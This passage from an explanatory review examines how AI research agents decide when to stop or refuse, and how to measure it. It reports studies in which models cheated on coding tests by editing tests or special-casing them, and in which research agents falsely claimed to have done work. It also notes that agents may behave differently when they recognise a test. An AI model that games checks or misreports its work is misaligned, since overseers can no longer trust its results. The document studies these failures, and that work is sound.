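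The copies might not be independent either, since they come from the same model. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that new runs kept arriving at the same idea, and copies of an agent could also repeat the same mistake. Eight failures might then reflect the model's limits more than the idea's. A stronger model would need new labels, because it could succeed where the old one failed.

### When a task has no honest solution

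An agent with no good way to stop may cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. A program could pass only by breaking the instructions, so the pass rate measured cheating.

GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set of 349 tasks from real software projects. Models edited the tests, wrote code that recognised a particular test, or counted how often a function had run so that the function could give different answers to the same question. In one case GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any text.

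The harness had made stopping difficult because it kept reporting failed tests and prompting the model to try again, even though the model had been instructed to stop. Zhong and colleagues then gave the models a phrase that would end the run and call for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks fell only slightly. Adding the phrase had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

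On a set of shorter tasks, stricter instructions also reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Cheating was more common on tasks whose original versions were easier, so models weren't cheating only because they found the work too hard.

The experiment used 2025 models and gave them no reward for taking the exit. It therefore shows what happens when an exit is available, but not what a model would learn if training rewarded taking it. That reward would have to be higher than the average reward for cheating. Zhong and colleagues also had language models look for cheating in the records of these software tasks, and the better one caught at most 65% of it. If a grader with that detection rate scored the training runs, a cheat that satisfied the tests would earn 0.35 on average, more than the 0.2 for an honest stop.

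Raising q above 0.35 would remove the incentive to cheat, but the agent would then give up whenever its chance of success was below 35%. Developers could instead deduct 0.25 whenever the grader caught a cheat. Cheating would then score 0.35 − 0.65 × 0.25 on average, or about 0.19, slightly less than the 0.2 for stopping honestly. But honest work that the grader wrongly flagged would lose points too.

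### False claims in research papers

Research agents also report work they haven't done. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 unpublished ideas for follow-up studies, almost all from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. Nine agents each attempted all 15 and wrote papers on their results. An AI judge checked the papers against conditions that the scientists had reviewed and the agents could read beforehand. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 68, the agent falsely claimed to have completed some of the work.

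Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs. In 34 of them, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement, then recorded the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, developed a method that missed its efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent gave up, too soon by the scientists' standard, and wrote a paper about these results without hiding the failure.

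The harness may have encouraged false claims because it relaunched any agent that ended its session, up to five times, unless the agent judged its submission complete. But Lee and colleagues didn't test a different rule for ending sessions, so it's unclear whether this one caused the claims. Under the same rules, GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, while six agents passed on none. An honest account of a failed project could have passed that check but would still have missed the scientists' targets.

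Most of the unsupported numbers were misattributed rather than made up. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions against the agents' own files and found 53 reported results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, such as a baseline's score that the agent reported as the new method's. Only six had no source in the files. In other cases, an agent claimed ten repeats when its records showed nine.

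Careless record-keeping could explain many of these errors, and an honest exit wouldn't fix that. But the check doesn't rule out invented work, because a number can have a genuine source even if the agent never ran some other experiment it described. The number of failures also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge grade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge passed 6.

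An experiment could test whether agents make false claims partly because they get no credit for quitting. Researchers could give the same agents the same projects and let a randomly chosen half submit an honest account of unfinished work for partial credit. If false claims were rarer in that half, the lack of credit for quitting would be part of the cause.

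## How could one measure whether an agent quits at the right time?

A final score can't show whether an agent quit at the right time. Zhang and colleagues tested agents with a search tool that could break. Qwen3-8B answered 46% of questions correctly when it was told its budget and 47% when the harness enforced a stopping rule, even though only the rule made its stopping depend on the evidence.

One could instead check whether an agent stops more often after four or five useless results in a row than after one or two. Zhang and colleagues had planned to use this measure, but long runs of failures come late, when the budget is also running out, so a simulated agent that considered only elapsed time scored +0.5. Their time-matched contrast avoids this problem by comparing decisions made at the same step. When told its budget, Qwen3-32B scored +0.32 on the original measure and 0.00 on the time-matched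 contrast.

Srinivasan and Paragiri point out that a score doesn't show when a failed candidate has ruled out a whole direction. And if every task has a solution, as in AutoLab, a high score doesn't show whether the agent would ever give up.

### Errors, delay and regret

If a tester knows how each line of inquiry would have ended, four measures are possible:

- the false-kill rate, which is the share of lines that would have succeeded that the agent drops
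- the false-continue rate, which is the share of lines that will fail on which the agent is still working when its budget ends
- the delay, which is the time or money the agent uses after the evidence was sufficient to stop
- the regret, which is the gap between the agent's average return and that of a decider who knows the outcome

A tester has to report false kills and false continues together, because an agent can avoid all false continues by dropping every line of inquiry, or all false kills by dropping none.

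In the running example, the evidence is sufficient on day 14, so an agent that quits on day 20 has a delay of six days and one that quits on day 10 has a delay of minus four days. An average can mislead when an agent stops early on some problems and late on others. Zhang and colleagues report that, when given a broken tool, Search-R1, a model trained to search, answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%, so its average stopping time would describe neither group.

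In the running example, regret is how far an agent's average earnings fall short of those of a decider that knows in advance whether the idea can work. That decider earns 80 units on average from a workable idea and never starts a hopeless one, so it averages 40 overall. The table shows the regret of agents with different deadlines.

| Agent quits after | Lost by dropping workable ideas | Spent on hopeless ideas | Regret |
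|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 24.3 | 5.0 | 29.3 |
| 14 days | 9.9 | 14.0 | 23.9 |
| 20 days | 5.4 | 20.0 | 25.4 |
| 30 days | 2.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 |

Even the best deadline has a regret of 23.9 units, because no agent can know at the start whether the idea will work. To judge an agent's decisions, a tester should subtract this unavoidable regret from the agent's total. The agent that quits on day 20 then loses 1.5 units through poor timing, and the one that quits on day 30 loses 8.1. Zhang and colleagues similarly compared agents with the best simple stopping rule they could find in hindsight. Agents without help were 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than that rule.

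### Tasks that an agent should refuse

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of error with 263 pairs of tasks, such as managing files or bookings. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but not the other, which has a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing tool or two contradictory records. The agent can spot the problem from its instructions or list of tools in 166 pairs, but only during the work in the other 97.

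An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that guesses averages at most 25%. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out but only 65.4% of those it should have refused, while the figures for Claude were 76.5% and 79.0%.

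Agents scored lowest when evidence conflicted, averaging 28%, compared with 67% when tools were missing. In 74% of the cases where a problem appeared during the work and the agent failed to stop, the agent had already seen the problem. Some agents cancelled a flight and only then noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. These results suggest agents often fail to act on the evidence they have. But one fact is enough to settle each task, so the test doesn't measure how long an agent would persist as weak evidence against an idea accumulates.

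Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured delay more directly in *HopRefusalBench*. They gave ten models 889 questions that require several linked facts but have no proper answer, because of a false premise, missing context or a fact that nobody knows. Each model could search up to eight times. An AI judge then found the first point where the model had enough evidence to refuse, and the researchers counted the tokens the model used after that. This method separates timely refusals from late ones and from runs that never reached a decision.

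| Model | Refused for the right reason | Answered anyway | Ran out of searches | Tokens used after sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% | 2,457 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% | 2,808 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% | 704 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.7% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 10,321 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% | 2,561 |

GPT-5.4 wasted the fewest tokens, but mainly because it answered questions it should have refused. The last column also leaves out runs that used all eight searches, which probably include many of the longest delays. Qwen3.6-27B used all its searches on more than half the questions, yet its average looks modest. A test of delay should report these runs separately and count what they used.

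Every model did better when the flaw came at the end of the chain of facts than at the beginning or in the middle. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, refused 55.4% of questions with a flaw at the end and about 30% of those with an earlier flaw. The steps after an early flaw may have made the question look sound. A research plan could mislead an agent in the same way if an early assumption is false but the later steps look reasonable.

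Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made solvable tasks impossible with a method called FeasiGen. They had three models solve each task, then removed the tools that appeared in every successful run. People checked 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7% of those were impossible.

Before starting each task, nine models had to judge whether it was feasible. Their false-continue rates, the share of impossible tasks they went ahead with, ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for the small Qwen3.5-9B. Continuing used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping. When one model planned the work and another carried it out, the rate fell to between 2.6% and 19.6%, perhaps because the planner first had to list the tools it needed. Because these rates cover only impossible tasks, they don't show whether planners also refused more feasible ones.

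Tests of research and programming agents include a few similar tasks. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues) includes 200 programming tasks in which someone has already fixed the bug and the agent should change nothing. One of the 82 tasks in *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the agent can recognise a dead end by having it read the logs of five failed attempts to tune a text classifier and recommend whether to continue. A single task can't distinguish good judgement from a habit of recommending a stop, and the agent is judging someone else's work rather than its own.

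### A year of greenhouse trials

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) tests agents on slow experiments that they can't undo. An agent runs four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year and chooses six settings for each crop, such as temperature and hours of extra light. A crop takes 180 days. The agent can take measurements as the crop grows, but it learns the profit only at the end. It can stop a crop early, but then loses that crop. At the end of the year it recommends one set of settings, and a program calculates the profit those settings would make in weather the agent hasn't seen.

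Three low-cost language models competed with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to choose the most promising next trial. The table gives the average profit in euros per square metre at 48 sites.

| Method | Settings chosen before any trials | Final recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
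| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |

Ding and Feng acknowledge that the comparison favours Bayesian optimisation, because it started from a standard grower's settings and they had tuned it on practice sites. The language models had neither advantage. But Bayesian optimisation also improved more during the year, by 4.28 euros compared with 1.27 to 2.65 for the models.

In SlowLab, the models stopped a growing crop in only one of the 288 campaigns that allowed measurements along the way, but the rules gave them little reason to stop. No crop can start after day 183, so a compartment planted on the first day has time for two crops, and stopping the first partway leaves time for only one more. The final score also ignores losses from bad crops, so limiting those losses doesn't improve it. SlowLab is therefore a better test of planning slow experiments than of quitting them. Charging the agent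 for each day a crop grows would give it a reason to stop a failing one.

Ding and Feng also gave the evidence from 64 campaigns to other methods, but none made significantly better recommendations from it, so the models' main weakness was probably their choice of starting point and trials, not how they read the results. A tester could study stopping the same way, by giving an agent's evidence to several good deciders. If they also choose to continue, the evidence was probably too weak to justify stopping.

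### A test for research itself

Nobody seems to have combined these measures in a test of research agents. The following proposal has four parts, and researchers have tried versions of each on other tasks.

First, the tester would mix lines of inquiry known to work with lines known to fail, without telling the agent which is which. The lines could come in pairs that share the same question, code and method, with an effect planted in only one of the two datasets. Some of the workable lines should show no success at first, or an agent could score well by dropping anything that doesn't work immediately.

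The agent should know roughly what share of the test's lines of inquiry can work, how much a success is worth and what each day costs. Otherwise it could judge the evidence well and still stop at the wrong time because it guessed one of these wrong.

Second, the tester would continue dropped lines of inquiry from saved states, as in the proposal for training, because an agent may invent an approach that nobody has tried, even on a question with a known answer. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used 15,576 such continuations to find the point at which an agent could no longer recover. Restarting from the point the continuations identified raised the success rate by 13 percentage points, while restarting from the steps that AI judges had blamed lowered it by 3 to 8 points. Having an AI judge read the log is therefore a poor substitute for continuing the run.

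The tester needs enough continuations to rule out bad luck. If four independent continuations all fail, the chance of success could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. If sixteen all fail, the upper limit is 17%. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robots, starts with four continuations from each saved point and increases the number to sixteen where the result is close.

The copies must also start from the same state as the original agent. In *RippleCP* (2026), a coding agent's saved state contains its files and history but no running programs, so a research agent restored this way could lose an unfinished training job. *SecondChance* (2026) describes checking each restored state against recorded values before the agent acts.

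Third, the tester would double the budget to see whether the agent stops at the same point. The smaller budget must already allow a fair trial of the idea. Otherwise the agent may have a good reason to use the extra time, for example to try an approach that takes a week.

Fourth, an evaluation could let the agent report failure without penalty. An accurate report on a hopeless line would get full marks, but giving up on a workable line would still count as a false kill. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues didn't offer this option. In *AutoResearch*, an agent working on three prediction tasks ended one line when progress levelled off and kept the negative result, but nobody continued that line to see whether stopping was right.

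| Part of the test | What researchers have done | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mix of good and bad lines | Paired tasks for agents that use tools (Liu and colleagues) | Pairs of research projects |
| Continuing from saved states | Thousands of continuations on other agent tasks | Continuing lines that a research agent dropped |
| Doubled budget | Search agents (Zhang and colleagues) | Research agents |
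| Reporting failure without penalty | Programming tasks with an exit, and three runs in *AutoResearch* | Comparing research agents with and without the option |

### Unknown answers and high costs

With planted effects, the tester knows the right answer, but the questions are artificial. For more realistic questions, the tester could ask researchers which approaches failed in their unpublished projects. This is weaker evidence, since those approaches might work for someone else. On an open question, continuations can show what this agent would have achieved with the remaining budget, but they can't prove that an idea is wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values*, 31% of the continuations ran out of budget and counted as failures.

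Testing real projects would also be expensive. At the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each run, testing 200 lines could use $600,000 of model time, not counting any continuations. Testing fewer lines gives less precise results. If an agent drops 5 of 20 workable lines, its measured false-kill rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 49%. If it drops 25 of 100, the range narrows to between 17% and 35%.

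Simulations cost much less. Ding and Feng spent less than $19 on language models for their whole study. A tester could therefore measure error rates on many short simulated projects and use a few real ones to check whether agents behave similarly. The simulator needs checking too, because changing one assumption about heat loss in the greenhouses removed MiMo's disadvantage.

### Leaked answers and agents that recognise a test

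An agent may persist with a method because it knows from its training data that the method works. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues suggest that models which answered tasks without the tools they needed may have memorised the answers. In 91 of 100 cases they checked by hand, the model had answered without calling any required tool. But their counts of impossible tasks that models "completed" are identical to their counts of tasks on which models continued, so we can't tell from them how many answers were correct.

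New test material reduces the risk of leaks. Liu and colleagues can generate new tasks automatically, and Ding and Feng give each greenhouse site different hidden properties. To test agents on real research, the tester could use unpublished projects, as in the shadow evaluations.

An agent may also behave differently if it realises someone is testing whether it quits. It might search for the planted flaw instead of judging the idea, or assume that every task in a test has a solution. Cheng and colleagues asked models directly whether each task was feasible, which revealed the purpose of the test, while Xie and colleagues gave no instruction to refuse. In Bose's tests, described earlier, naming a famous experiment sometimes changed a model's behaviour. A tester could hide a few test lines of inquiry among ordinary projects, then give the agent identical lines labelled as tests and compare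 its decisions. A large difference would mean results from the labelled version are a poor guide to real work.

### When a dead line later succeeds

A line of inquiry that fails today may work with a better model, more data or a new way of measuring. It may also succeed after people have given up on it, as the cancer drug nintedanib did. The labels in a stopping test should therefore include the conditions under which a line failed, such as the model, the budget and the date.

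Even an agent that stops well can be expected to drop some lines that later succeed. If ten lines each have a 5% chance of success and the agent sensibly drops them all, there is a 40% chance that at least one would have worked. The tester should save the dropped lines and retry a sample of them when a stronger model becomes available. If one succeeds, the tester should change its label for future tests but keep the verdict on the agent's original decision.
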